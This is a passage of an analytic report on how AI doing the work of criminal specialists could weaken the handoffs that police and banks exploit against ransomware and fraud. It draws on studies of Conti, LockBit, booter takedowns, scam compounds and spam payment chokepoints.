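# How AI that replaces criminal specialists affects the points where crime can be stopped

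## What is a criminal division of labour, and why do handoffs expose offenders?

In a criminal division of labour, several people each carry out one part of a crime and rely on others for the rest. Ransomware, fraud and drug supply mostly work this way. Police, banks and regulators have come to depend on this arrangement, because offenders who need one another have to find, talk to and pay each other, and any of those dealings can lead to an arrest. Artificial intelligence matters here because it can do some of the work that offenders used to get from specialists.

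A typical ransomware attack involves many people. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A developer writes the software. An initial access broker sells entry to a company's network that someone has already broken into. An affiliate, meaning an attacker who uses a ransomware group's software and infrastructure for a share of the ransom, buys that access, takes over the network, copies the data and encrypts it. Someone negotiates with the victim. A hosting firm that advertises itself as resistant to police takedowns keeps the servers online. A launderer handles the cash-out, turning the cryptocurrency into money that the offenders can safely spend. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency,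 describes most of this chain. The agencies note that offenders can sell each function to one another as a service, though one person sometimes performs several.

Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, was a broker in chains like this. In March 2026 a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison for his part in dozens of attacks, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He found weaknesses in company networks and sold access to the Yanluowang ransomware group and others, who locked the data and demanded ransoms, sometimes of tens of millions of dollars. According to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*, he charged up to $1,000 for access plus a percentage of the proceeds, and two of his victims paid about $1.5 million between them. His up-front fee was tiny compared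 with the ransoms.

Each dealing in the chain is a handoff, a point where one offender depends on another for goods, access, a service or payment. In role absorption, one offender uses AI to do work that he used to buy from or share with a specialist, such as a developer, broker or negotiator. If he absorbs enough roles, he becomes a lone operator, who runs a crime without human partners in its main steps. The question is what the authorities lose when this happens.

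### Crime scripts and illicit networks

Finding the handoffs in a crime requires knowing its steps. Criminologists set these out in a crime script, an account of how a type of crime is carried out, from preparation to getting away with the money. Derek Cornish introduced the idea in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He borrowed it from cognitive scientists, who had proposed that people know how to behave in a restaurant because they carry a script in their heads: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. Cornish applied the format to crimes such as mugging on the subway. The mugger prepares, usually somewhere else, enters the station, waits for the right conditions, closes in, robs the victim, deals with the aftermath and gets out. Each scene has its own roles, props and locations.

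Writing out every step of a crime reveals steps that people would otherwise neglect. Cornish gives the example of professional car theft, whose steps are theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Police tend to know most about disguise, because their job is to identify stolen cars, and they collect less of the information that would help to prevent the theft. He also warns that stealing a car for a joyride and stealing one for export are different scripts with different weak points, so a measure that stops one may do nothing about the other. Likewise, AI may replace much of the specialist work in one crime and little in another.

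An illicit network is the set of people who carry out such steps and the ties between them. Researchers draw the members as "nodes" and their dealings as lines, and *Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* lists network studies of Italian mafias, Dutch cannabis growing and Nigerian fraud. Some ties matter far more than others. A chokepoint is a step that many offenders must pass through and few people can supply, so blocking it stops many crimes. Finding a lookout involves a handoff, but it is not a chokepoint because almost anyone can be a lookout.

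Writers on organised crime and terrorism have often described illicit networks as fluid, resilient and very hard for governments to fight. In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008) called this pessimism premature. They thought scholars had been too quick to compare illicit networks to networks of legitimate firms.

### What specialisation brings, and what it costs

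Legal scholar Neal Katyal (2003), in *Conspiracy Theory*, uses the economics of the firm to explain why criminals gain from working together. A bank robbery needs people with weapons, someone to plan and someone to keep watch, and each does better by sticking to one job. A standing group also saves its members from having to find and bargain with new partners for every crime. Katyal is following the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because buying everything on the open market costs too much.

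In ransomware, dividing the labour mostly improves skill, speed and scale. Brokers sift through large numbers of compromised networks and pick out the valuable ones, so an affiliate can start with a promising victim. The NCSC and NCA report that brokers resell access for thousands of dollars, depending on the victim. Software was cheap even before AI could write it, and the source code of one ransomware program went on sale for as little as $2,000. The small groups that bought code outright were less likely to extract large ransoms, and they often lacked the connections for the more profitable arrangements. Lack of code was therefore not what held them back, and an AI system that only wrote code would have given them something they could already buy cheaply.

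Dividing the work also has drawbacks for offenders. They have to trust people they cannot sue. The leader of the group behind Conti, once one of the largest ransomware brands, appears to have left in early 2022 with most of the money for wages, and the remaining members had to disband for a time. The National Crime Agency linked him to a cryptocurrency wallet that held about $95 million when he left. Partners also take a share of the proceeds. Groups that rent out ransomware used to keep around 45 percent of each ransom, until competition between them pushed the figure down. Running a large group also takes up its leader's time, as Katyal points out, and at some size the profits are no longer enough to pay everyone. Messages and payments leave records, and any partner may talk to the police.

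In 2007, Carlo Morselli and colleagues described this tension as a trade-off between efficiency and security, which became the standard account. A group that shares information and coordinates closely can move more goods and react faster, but more of its members know things that would convict the others. Splitting into sealed compartments and recruiting only trusted people makes a group harder to see into, but also slower and smaller. The evidence is inconsistent for a clean divide in which terrorists favour security and profit-seeking criminals favour efficiency, according to Manzi and Calderoni in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026). Scholars used to draw that contrast because terrorists can wait years between attacks, while profit-seeking criminals need steady income.

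Manzi and Calderoni used a computer model to compare drug trafficking groups organised for efficiency with groups organised for secrecy. They set the model's parameters using a large police investigation into a Camorra group in Naples. In the model, traffickers buy, package and sell drugs, recruit members and face waves of arrests over five years. Efficient groups did better when arrests were light. As arrests grew heavier, secretive groups became more likely to survive, partly because their lower visibility delayed the police. A simulation based on one case is weak evidence of how often either pattern occurs, but it supports the idea that the value of secrecy depends on how intensively the police pursue a group.

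Role absorption would weaken the trade-off between efficiency and security, because an offender who gets a specialist's work from software gains some of a group's efficiency without letting another person in on the crime.

### Exposure and leverage

Handoffs help the authorities through exposure and leverage, which AI may affect differently. Exposure is the chance that dealing with another person or company reveals an offender to the authorities. Leverage is the number of crimes stopped by removing one shared supplier.

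Volkov's case illustrates this exposure. The FBI obtained a server that held messages between a member of the ransomware gang and an account offering to sell access to victims' networks, according to The Record's *Russian hacker to plead guilty to aiding Yanluowang ransomware group*. Agents traced ransom payments to an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, which confirmed that the owner had verified the account with a Russian passport in Volkov's name. The payments also led to a co-conspirator then living in Indianapolis, according to CyberScoop.

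Working alone would have removed only part of this evidence. Without buyers, Volkov would have sent no sales messages for the FBI to read. But he would still have had to collect a ransom from the victim and cash it out, and the exchange that checked his passport was not a criminal partner.

The NCSC and NCA paper uses Genesis Market, a website that sold the stolen personal data of millions of people to fraudsters, to show how removing one supplier can disrupt many offenders. Britain worked with 17 countries to take the site offline, which cut off all its customers at once without anyone having to identify them. The National Crime Agency favours such targets because many ransomware offenders live in countries that will not hand them over, so investigating a single attack rarely achieves much. It therefore divides the cybercrime business into five pillars, including infrastructure, financial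 services and initial access, and goes after the suppliers in each. It is harder to tell how long the disruption lasts, because customers can move to another supplier.

A handoff can create high exposure but little leverage, or the reverse. Two burglars who work only with each other are badly exposed because either could turn the other in, but arresting one of them stops few crimes. A market that never learns its customers' names exposes them less, but closing it can disrupt thousands of them. An offender who replaces a partner with AI reduces his own exposure at once. Leverage shrinks more slowly, because a shared supplier remains worth targeting until a large share of its customers have left.

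### Katyal's argument about conspiracy

Under American law, agreeing to commit a crime is itself a crime, called conspiracy, and prosecutors can charge it even if the planned crime never happens. Katyal argues that the law does this because groups are more dangerous than individuals and also easier to disrupt.

Criminal groups are dangerous partly because their members specialise and partly because of psychology. People who identify with a group take more risks and are harder to talk out of a plan, and Katyal cites research in which people working alone doubted their performance more than people in groups did. But every member is a potential witness. Prosecutors threaten one conspirator with a long sentence and offer a shorter one in return for evidence against the rest, which American lawyers call flipping. In eighteenth-century London, offenders raced one another to become the "crown witness",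 who went free for testifying, and for much of the century the authorities had practically no other way of dealing with gangs. Conspirators must also communicate, and police can intercept what they send. Katyal notes that a lone criminal does not face these risks.

In his view the law exploits this by punishing people heavily for joining a conspiracy and reducing the punishment of those who defect. Fear of informers does further damage because leaders have to watch their own people and tell them less. The threat of flipping pushes a group towards the security side of the trade-off and makes it less productive.

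Critics dispute the premise that groups are more dangerous than individuals. Abraham Goldstein objected in 1959 that nobody had verified it empirically. *Requiring Proof of Conspiratorial Dangerousness* (Morrison, 2014) attributes his disagreement with Katyal to the fact that Katyal considers only criminal conspiracies, while Goldstein considers groups in general. Morrison would make prosecutors prove that a particular conspiracy was dangerous. *Abolish Conspiracy* (Bernick, 2026) goes further, calling conspiracy law's supposed benefits unsubstantiated and arguing that the law promotes surveillance of, and violence against, poor people of colour.

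The claim that partners supply evidence is better supported than the claim about danger. The Justice Department once told a court that it relied on witnesses testifying in return for leniency in thousands of cases a year. But those cases come from groups in which someone talked, and nobody has counted the groups whose members kept quiet. Even strangers can be loyal to each other. Katyal describes an experiment in which players learned that the other player, a stranger, had already betrayed them. Almost half of those who had also read a sad personal note from that player cooperated anyway, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

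Working alone also has disadvantages for offenders. Groups can post lookouts, pay bribes and spread responsibility so thinly that no member's guilt is easy to prove. A Massachusetts court in 1807 assumed that "a solitary offender may be easily detected and punished". Whether a lone offender with AI is harder to catch therefore depends on the balance of these advantages and disadvantages, which Katyal's theory does not settle.

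### Preventing crimes without catching anyone

Arrest is one use of a handoff. Situational crime prevention, the tradition to which Cornish's scripts belong, changes the circumstances of a crime so that fewer people attempt it or succeed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Situational Crime Prevention* gives five strategies:

- Increase the effort a crime takes, as steering locks do for car thieves.
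- Increase the risk of getting caught, for instance by encouraging neighbours to keep watch.
- Reduce the rewards, as a security firm does when it moves gold in unmarked trucks.
- Reduce provocations, such as the long queues and rude service that start fights.
- Remove excuses, by setting clear rules that nobody can claim not to have known.

Provocations and excuses matter less for organised crime. In *A Reply to Wortley's Critique of Situational Crime Prevention* (2003), Cornish and Clarke reason that measures against them work mainly on people who are half-hearted about offending, while committed offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. Handoffs affect all three. An offender who needs a launderer must make the effort to find one, risk that he is an informer, and give him a cut of the proceeds. If AI does the launderer's job, all three burdens ease at once, and other measures are needed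 to replace them.

### How cybercrime became specialised

Cybercrime began without a division of labour. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a time when a tiny number of fairly skilled people experimented individually, building their own tools and breaking into company and government networks. In the 1990s larger communities formed around them. Beginners used tools that others had made, often with little idea of how they worked, and some learned the skills that way.

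Then people began to sell criminal tools. Many were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up and run them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to sell the tools and the help together as a service. This is crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access or labour to other offenders. Hughes and colleagues write that since the 2000s, the steps of a single crime have split into separate industries, with some groups specialising in access to networks and others renting out networks of hijacked computers. Parts of the work now need almost no technical skill and go to low-paid staff.

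The change was never complete. Conti kept most of its operation in-house, according to the NCSC and NCA, and is thought to have paid most of its operators a salary plus commission. LockBit rented its software to independent affiliates. When one of them attacked Royal Mail, the British postal service, LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which affiliate had done it. Offenders have continued to choose between hiring, renting and doing the work themselves, and their choice can change when the cost of one option changes.

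Hughes and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one person could use AI to do the work of a whole criminal gang, a "Stand-Alone Complex". Their evidence from underground forums and chat channels suggests that the existing trade in criminal services has continued so far. If lone offenders do replace groups of specialists, the result would differ from the 1980s, when lone hackers did limited damage because so few people had the skill. AI systems can supply that skill to far more people than ever learned it.

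## Which handoffs do police attack in ransomware, and does it work?

Police have attacked nearly every handoff in ransomware. They have arrested affiliates, seized servers, frozen cryptocurrency, published the names of group leaders and given victims free tools for unlocking their files. Some groups never recovered, but it is much harder to show that ransomware has declined overall as a result, because affiliates and suppliers can move to another group.

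In *Your files have been encrypted*, Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2023) used 44 court documents and ten interviews with experts to write a crime script for ransomware. They found that groups invested heavily in software and servers, outsourced parts of the work and sometimes offered victims customer service. Customer service makes sense because victims have little reason to pay if they doubt they will receive a decryption key.

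*What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in stages. Offenders build the malware and infrastructure, get into a network, copy the victim's data, encrypt the files and negotiate. They then launder the money if the victim pays, or publish the data on a website known as a leak site if the victim refuses. In earlier work, Meurs and colleagues found that victims would pay ransoms 5.5 times larger when attackers had copied the data as well as encrypting it.

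A few groups carry out a large share of ransomware attacks, which gives the police leverage. Whelan, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups*, counted 865 attacks on organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain between 2020 and 2022. Conti, LockBit and Pysa were responsible for 37 percent of them. But most groups do not last long, whatever the police do. The median group was active for 1.36 years, and only three were active in all three years.

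### Access brokers and affiliates

Volkov's sales messages became evidence when the FBI obtained the server that held them. Police can also run the sites where criminals meet. The FBI once ran a criminal forum called DarkMarket from its Pittsburgh offices (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, *Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025). Dutch police later secretly took over Hansa, an online drug market, and received the customers who fled there when the authorities closed a rival market.

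Police can also go after the malware and stolen passwords that brokers depend on. INTERPOL's *A Comparative Threat Assessment on Counter Ransomware Interventions* (2024) compares nine kinds of measure across the stages of an attack. Disrupting the criminal market may deprive attackers of trusted suppliers or databases of stolen passwords, but INTERPOL says they quickly find new sources.

Some ransomware groups hardly need the open market for network access. Conti first got into many networks through Trickbot, a malware operation that shared members with it. Police who watched only the forums where access brokers advertise would have missed this handoff.

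### Inside Conti

In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's internal chats in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 168,000 of these messages, exchanged by 463 users over about 20 months.

One manager told the leader that he had 52 people on the main team, 16 reverse engineers who took software apart to see how it worked, six researchers, four people gathering information about targets from public sources, and a new team of three. Their wages came to about $146,000 a month. People elsewhere in the organisation broke into networks, negotiated with victims or hid the malware from antivirus software. Recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites. Some of the people they hired did not know what the company did, and asked why it paid them in cryptocurrency and never told them its name.

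All these employees made Conti easier to trace. Gray and colleagues found 419 Bitcoin addresses that the group had used for wages, and these addresses received $21.9 million. Some members had their money sent to exchanges such as Gemini and Binance, which check customers' identities. An offender who used AI for coding and research would have no such payroll for investigators to trace.

Conti also shared ransoms with affiliates. The money often went straight to two wallets in an exact ratio, most commonly 20 percent for Conti and the rest for the affiliate. Gray and colleagues used such splits to find 75 more addresses that had probably received ransoms for Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk, worth $83.9 million in total. A lone operator who kept the whole ransom would not produce this pattern, so investigators would lose one way of recognising ransoms.

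Police can attack the link between a group and its affiliates by seizing the control panel that affiliates log in to, arresting affiliates or imposing sanctions that make the group's members risky to deal with. But *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) describes affiliates moving between groups according to commission, type of ransomware and availability. Breaking up a group therefore does not necessarily stop the people who carried out its attacks.

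### Servers and decryption keys

Ransomware groups need servers for their leak sites, negotiations and stolen data, and sometimes someone else runs the servers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *INC Ransom affiliate model enabling targeting of critical networks* names a man who controlled the servers that received stolen data in a 2025 attack on a health ministry. INC Ransom claimed the attack.

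Seizing servers sometimes lets police prevent the publication of stolen data or recover keys that unlock victims' files. INTERPOL notes that these operations rarely help a victim during an attack, because they take a long time to prepare. The law can also slow them down. A public prosecutor told Meurs and colleagues that his country's legal code did not explicitly provide for takedowns, so prosecutors had to examine the nature and location of each server.

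Meurs and colleagues interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts, nine of whom thought that taking down a leak site had only a symbolic effect. One officer still saw some value in the damage to a group's reputation. A free decryption tool helps the victim more because it removes one reason to pay. But it cannot get stolen data back, and a group can change its software so the tool stops working.

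### Following the ransom

Ransom payments begin with legitimate companies. A victim who considers paying often hires a professional negotiator, who talks to the attackers, buys the cryptocurrency and sends it. Attackers try to hide the money after they receive it, but a negotiator has little reason to hide where it came from. Cable and colleagues used this to trace payments from a single source, probably a negotiator's account, to 465 likely ransom addresses, which had received $401 million between 2019 and 2022. More than 90 percent of the identified payments to Conti and Ryuk came from this source or from the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini.

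These companies are a chokepoint because a small number of them handle a great many ransoms. They are on the victim's side, so they stay in place even when an offender has AI carry out the whole intrusion, as a few offenders have begun to do. Bans on ransom payments would act at the same point.

The cash-out is concentrated as well. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) traced 19 addresses and found that most of the money ended up in two collecting addresses, apparently at two different exchanges. An exchange can freeze money held there when police ask. After Cl0p attacked Maastricht University in the Netherlands, the authorities seized some of the group's cryptocurrency and returned the ransom, but Cl0p carried on attacking other organisations.

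### What happened after 29 interventions

Meurs and colleagues tried to measure whether interventions against ransomware groups work. They used a list of 12,250 victims named on the leak sites of 134 groups by 4 March 2024. They then searched for reports of arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, free decryption tools and leak-site takedowns, and found 29 interventions, counting simultaneous actions against the same group as one. Police were not behind all of them. Ukrainian activists took down the Trigona group's site, and DarkSide, which attacked the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, may have closed its own.

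In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had already stopped operating or changed its name before the intervention. Police arrested people linked to DoppelPaymer in February 2023, for example, but the group had last listed a victim in September 2021. After the other 17 interventions, the group kept operating in eight cases, disappeared in seven and changed its name in two.

| Intervention | Already stopped or renamed | Continued | Stopped | Changed name |
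|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown plus arrest, decryption tool or both | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Some of the 17 interventions targeted the same group. Cl0p and LockBit each appear twice among the eight cases in which a group continued. Groups stopped after five of the eight interventions that included a takedown, and after two of the nine that did not. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

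"Stopped" means that no new victims appeared on the group's leak site. This is a reasonable sign, but it can mislead. Groups usually list victims who have not paid, so a group that attacked less and got paid more often could seem to have stopped. Taking down a leak site also removes the researchers' measure of activity, at least until the group builds another site. The group's members may also still be working under a name that nobody has connected to the old one. Nine months after police shut down Hive in January 2023, Hunters International appeared with Hive's software. Hive's operators said they had sold it, and Meurs and colleagues counted Hive as stopped.

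The larger problem is that the seven have no comparison group. Meurs and colleagues tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, and found that it was. But some would have stopped anyway. In the Australian data, Conti closed itself down in 2022 and Pysa disappeared for unknown reasons. A useful test would compare groups that the police attacked with similar groups that they left alone over the same period.

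Meurs and colleagues also conclude that groups that kept operating typically had fewer victims afterwards. Victim counts fell in six of their nine before-and-after comparisons, but the average change was not statistically significant. Avaddon listed 23 victims before a decryption tool became available and 173 afterwards. Cl0p listed 66 before six people who allegedly laundered its money were arrested in 2021, and 464 afterwards. The periods before and after differ in length, so the changes in victim counts are not good measures of how fast the groups were working.

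Police were more likely to intervene against groups that had more victims and more large companies among those victims. One police officer advised the researchers to study only groups with more than about 20 victims, since "the smaller groups are not that interesting." This focus is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that the results mostly describe prominent groups and that someone who attacks a handful of small firms may never become a target. A lone operator would lose this advantage if AI let him attack hundreds of companies, because he would start to look like the groups that police already pursue.

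Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent, varied small interventions instead of a few big ones. Their data barely test this, because they did not compare a campaign of small actions with a large action.

### LockBit after Operation Cronos

In February 2024, in Operation Cronos, agencies from 12 countries worked with Europol, the European Union's police agency, to seize LockBit's infrastructure and get into its internal systems. They also identified the man behind LockBitSupp, the account used to speak for the group, and several affiliates (Phipps and Nurse, 2026, *Inside ransomware groups*). Governments imposed sanctions on LockBit's administrators and affiliates. The operation gave anyone who had used the group's control panel reason to worry about what the police knew about them.

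The figures in Meurs and colleagues' study end about two weeks later, by which time LockBit had listed 19 more victims, so it counts as having continued. LockBit relaunched and kept attacking, but its revenue fell by almost 80 percent over the rest of 2024, according to an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

In May 2025 somebody hacked the new LockBit and published its database, which covered December 2024 to April 2025. Castaño and colleagues found 75 user accounts, of which LockBit had labelled 62 "newbie" and only five "verified". LockBit was also running a cheap scheme for recruiting inexperienced affiliates. At least seven people seem to have stayed on from before Operation Cronos, judging by their usernames. The group had stored everyone's passwords unencrypted, which suggests it had not become much more careful.

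LockBit could still recruit, but apparently not the sort of affiliates who had made it rich. Nobody knows how many of those affiliates gave up crime and how many took their skills to a competitor. Phipps and Nurse, who reviewed more than 500 sources on Conti, LockBit and BlackCat, recommend undermining groups' brands, targeting their affiliate networks and exposing key members. The LockBit case is evidence that this can weaken a particular group. Police would have much less to undermine if an attacker worked alone and had no brand.

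### Removing shared suppliers

Operation Endgame, another campaign that Europol coordinates, targets services that many groups use. It began in May 2024 with droppers, which are programs that infect a computer and then install other criminals' malware on it. Police made four arrests, took down more than 100 servers and took control of over 2,000 internet domains. The droppers they targeted included Trickbot, which had given Conti access to victims' computers. In May 2025 police took down about 300 more servers and sought the arrest of 20 people. They targeted Trickbot again, along with Bumblebee, another dropper from the 2024 operation. That November they took down more than 1,000 servers, many of them connected with Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords.

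Closing a dropper service should prevent more attacks than arresting one affiliate. But counts of servers and domains taken down don't measure how many attacks the police prevented. Trickbot and Bumblebee also reappeared, which suggests that some of the disruption was temporary.

The best measurements of what happens when police remove shared suppliers come from a simpler crime than ransomware, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Anyone can order one from a website known as a booter, with subscriptions from a few dollars a month. The customers are often teenagers, some of whom want to knock opponents out of online games. Sensors around the internet record these attacks, so researchers can count them before and after a police operation.

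On 14 December 2022 the FBI and its partners seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Britain's National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters that warned the people who signed up. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose targets, tracked the effects in four sets of attack data.

The operation damaged the sellers. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same web address, but the new addresses got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. Some of the larger booters had been reselling their capacity to smaller ones, and automated requests for attacks through the seized sites fell by about 80 percent in a week.

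Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, then recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues treat even that drop as an upper limit on the campaign's effect, since attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Customers may have moved to new booters or found other ways to attack. Two major services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters advertised, survived the whole campaign.

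In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. This counts somewhat against the recommendation that police make small, frequent strikes. But forum users were more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, and some operators advertised their source code for sale and looked for other work.

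An earlier, much cheaper measure worked for longer. For six months from December 2017, the National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

Ransomware suppliers are probably harder to replace than booters, because an affiliate has to trust a new broker or launderer with large sums, while a booter can return with a new web address and a message to its customers. The evidence on booters therefore probably understates the effect of operations like Endgame. Researchers also need to count attacks, because counting only the booters that closed would have missed the recovery.

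### Payments and the number of groups

Ransomware has no comparable count of attacks, so people often judge the police by how much victims pay. Chainalysis estimates that payments rose from $220 million in 2019 to $905 million in 2020 and $983 million in 2021, fell to $567 million in 2022, then rose to $1.1 billion in 2023. Early in 2025, the company estimated that they had fallen to about $814 million in 2024, the year of Operation Cronos. *Ransomware is booming the criminals are just getting paid less*, an article from March 2026, draws on Chainalysis's work to describe payments falling while attacks increase. It reports that attacks in Australia and New Zealand doubled in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

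Early estimates of ransom payments tend to rise as investigators identify more of the addresses that received them. Chainalysis first put the 2020 total at $350 million, well under half of its later figure. A small fall in the latest year can therefore shrink or disappear when the estimate is revised.

Even a lasting fall in payments could have several causes. Victims may have better backups, or may no longer believe that criminals delete stolen data. Payments also fell sharply in 2022, when police were active and Russia invaded Ukraine, but they reached a record the next year. Attack counts may be inflated because many come from leak sites, where groups have an interest in appearing active.

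The number of active groups is even harder to interpret. Whelan and colleagues counted 19 groups in their four countries in 2020, 38 in 2021 and 42 in 2022. NetWalker, the most active group of 2020, went from 35 attacks to two after American authorities acted against it in January 2021. Yet attacks by all groups rose from 218 in 2020 to 338 in 2021. The growing number of groups could mean that police are breaking up the big ones or that starting a new one has become easier, and these explanations have opposite implications for the police.

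## Which handoffs do police, banks and platforms attack in fraud?

Fraudsters depend on legitimate companies at almost every step. They reach victims through phone networks and social media, and collect money through banks, card networks and cryptocurrency services. Banks and platforms can therefore block a fraud without an arrest. Pressure on payment accounts has badly hurt some illegal businesses. Closing the marketplaces that supply scam operators has done less, because much of the trade has moved elsewhere within weeks.

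### The script of an investment scam

In an investment scam, the offender persuades a victim to put money into something that does not exist, often through a fake cryptocurrency trading site. In a romance scam, the offender pretends to love the victim and asks for money. Many offenders combine the two, spending weeks on a friendship or courtship before they mention an investment. Criminals call this "pig butchering", comparing those weeks to fattening a pig before slaughter.

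RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, puts worldwide losses from online scams at $442 billion in 2025. It lists three things a scam operator needs: people to target, a way to contact and deceive them, and a way to move the money. Contact details come from data breaches, social media profiles and companies that trade in personal data. To reach victims, the operator needs SIM cards, social media accounts under invented identities and a convincing investment site. Somebody then has to write to each victim, often for weeks. When the victim pays, the money goes to a cryptocurrency wallet or to a money mule, someone whose bank account or identity criminals use to move it. Launderers pass it on until the operator can safely spend it.

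An operator can buy nearly all of this, so the script contains many handoffs. Some suppliers are much easier to replace than others.

### Scam compounds and forced workers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia turned empty resorts and hotels into compounds for large-scale fraud. RUSI estimates that the compounds hold 300,000 trafficked workers, who must defraud strangers online under threat of torture, sexual violence and death. The operations have owners, managers who run the teams, recruiters who bring people in, and workers who write to victims, a job that AI could increasingly do. Outside suppliers provide other goods and services, and some sell tasers and electrified shackles.

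Forced workers in a criminal network have no share of the profits to protect and good reason to testify, so they ought to be a greater risk to the operator than any willing partner. The operator limits that risk by locking them in.

Police need the host country's cooperation to raid a scam compound, and according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals*, scam revenue amounts to nearly half of GDP in some of these countries. In April 2026 the U.S. Treasury (2026) sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Kok An, and what it called his criminal network.

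American authorities have therefore done much of their work from outside. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* describes charges against two Chinese nationals, the freezing of $700 million in cryptocurrency, and the seizure of 503 scam websites and a Telegram channel that criminals had used to recruit workers. Seizing a compound does not always stop the people involved. After law enforcement seized the Shunda compound, the two men tried to set up the same scheme at another compound in Cambodia, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Scam Center Strike Force Targets Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (2026). Thai police arrested them in 2026 for immigration violations as they tried to return to Burma.

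### Accounts and phone numbers

Scammers need phone numbers and online accounts in bulk. Some get them from a SIM farm, a set of devices holding many SIM cards, which lets one operator pose as many people when sending messages or registering accounts. Phone companies and platforms can cut off the numbers and accounts they find. During a "Disruption Week" whose results American prosecutors announced in June 2026, companies interrupted millions of social media, email and internet accounts used by criminals in Southeast Asia, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). But scammers can open new accounts, so the lasting effect depends on how quickly and cheaply they do it.

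Price is a better measure. Google (2015) studied everything criminals needed to register accounts in bulk, and used what it learned to raise the black-market price of Google accounts by 30 to 40 percent. An increase of that size could ruin a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent from each message, but it would matter much less to a scam operator who hopes to take thousands of dollars from one victim.

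### Which banks handled the payments for spam?

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, is the best-known study of chokepoints in online crime. The researchers followed spam from the message to the customer's payment to find the step where sellers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam that they and their partners received between August and October 2010. They visited enough of the sites to cover 98 percent of the links, and grouped those that sold medicines, copies of luxury goods or pirated software by who ran them. The sites of the 45 sellers they identified accounted for 38 percent of all the links.

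The spammers usually advertised these shops for a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale, while the seller handled the website, the payments and the delivery.

Levchenko and colleagues then placed orders themselves to find out which banks the sellers used. A card payment passes from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. The researchers paid with prepaid Visa cards from a company that gave them the transaction records, so they could identify each seller's bank. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 went through fully. All but seven of these 56 orders arrived.

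Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, provided payment services for over 95 percent of the goods that the spam advertised. The 95 percent is a share of spam, and a seller who sends a lot of spam does not necessarily sell a lot. The researchers also assumed that each seller used one bank for all its sites, which was true in almost every case they checked.

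Other parts of the trade were concentrated too, but banking was a chokepoint because few banks would knowingly accept high-risk sellers and replacing a bank was slow. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised web addresses, but a new address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of firms would host a website. A new bank account for a high-risk seller required checks that took days or weeks, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would provide one in less than five days.

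Levchenko and colleagues kept placing test orders for four months after the study. Many sellers stayed with the same bank, and those that moved nearly always chose another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments with banks on such a list. They thought a few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open accounts, though they expected political difficulties.

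### What happened when the accounts closed?

Card networks and brand owners soon tested the idea. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served high-risk sellers and increased the fines. From that November, brand owners made test purchases from sellers copying their products and complained to the card networks, which could then press the sellers' banks to act.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 25 online pharmacies and 15 sellers of pirated software through this campaign. Over two years they placed 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained information about roughly 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases an account disappeared within 30 days.

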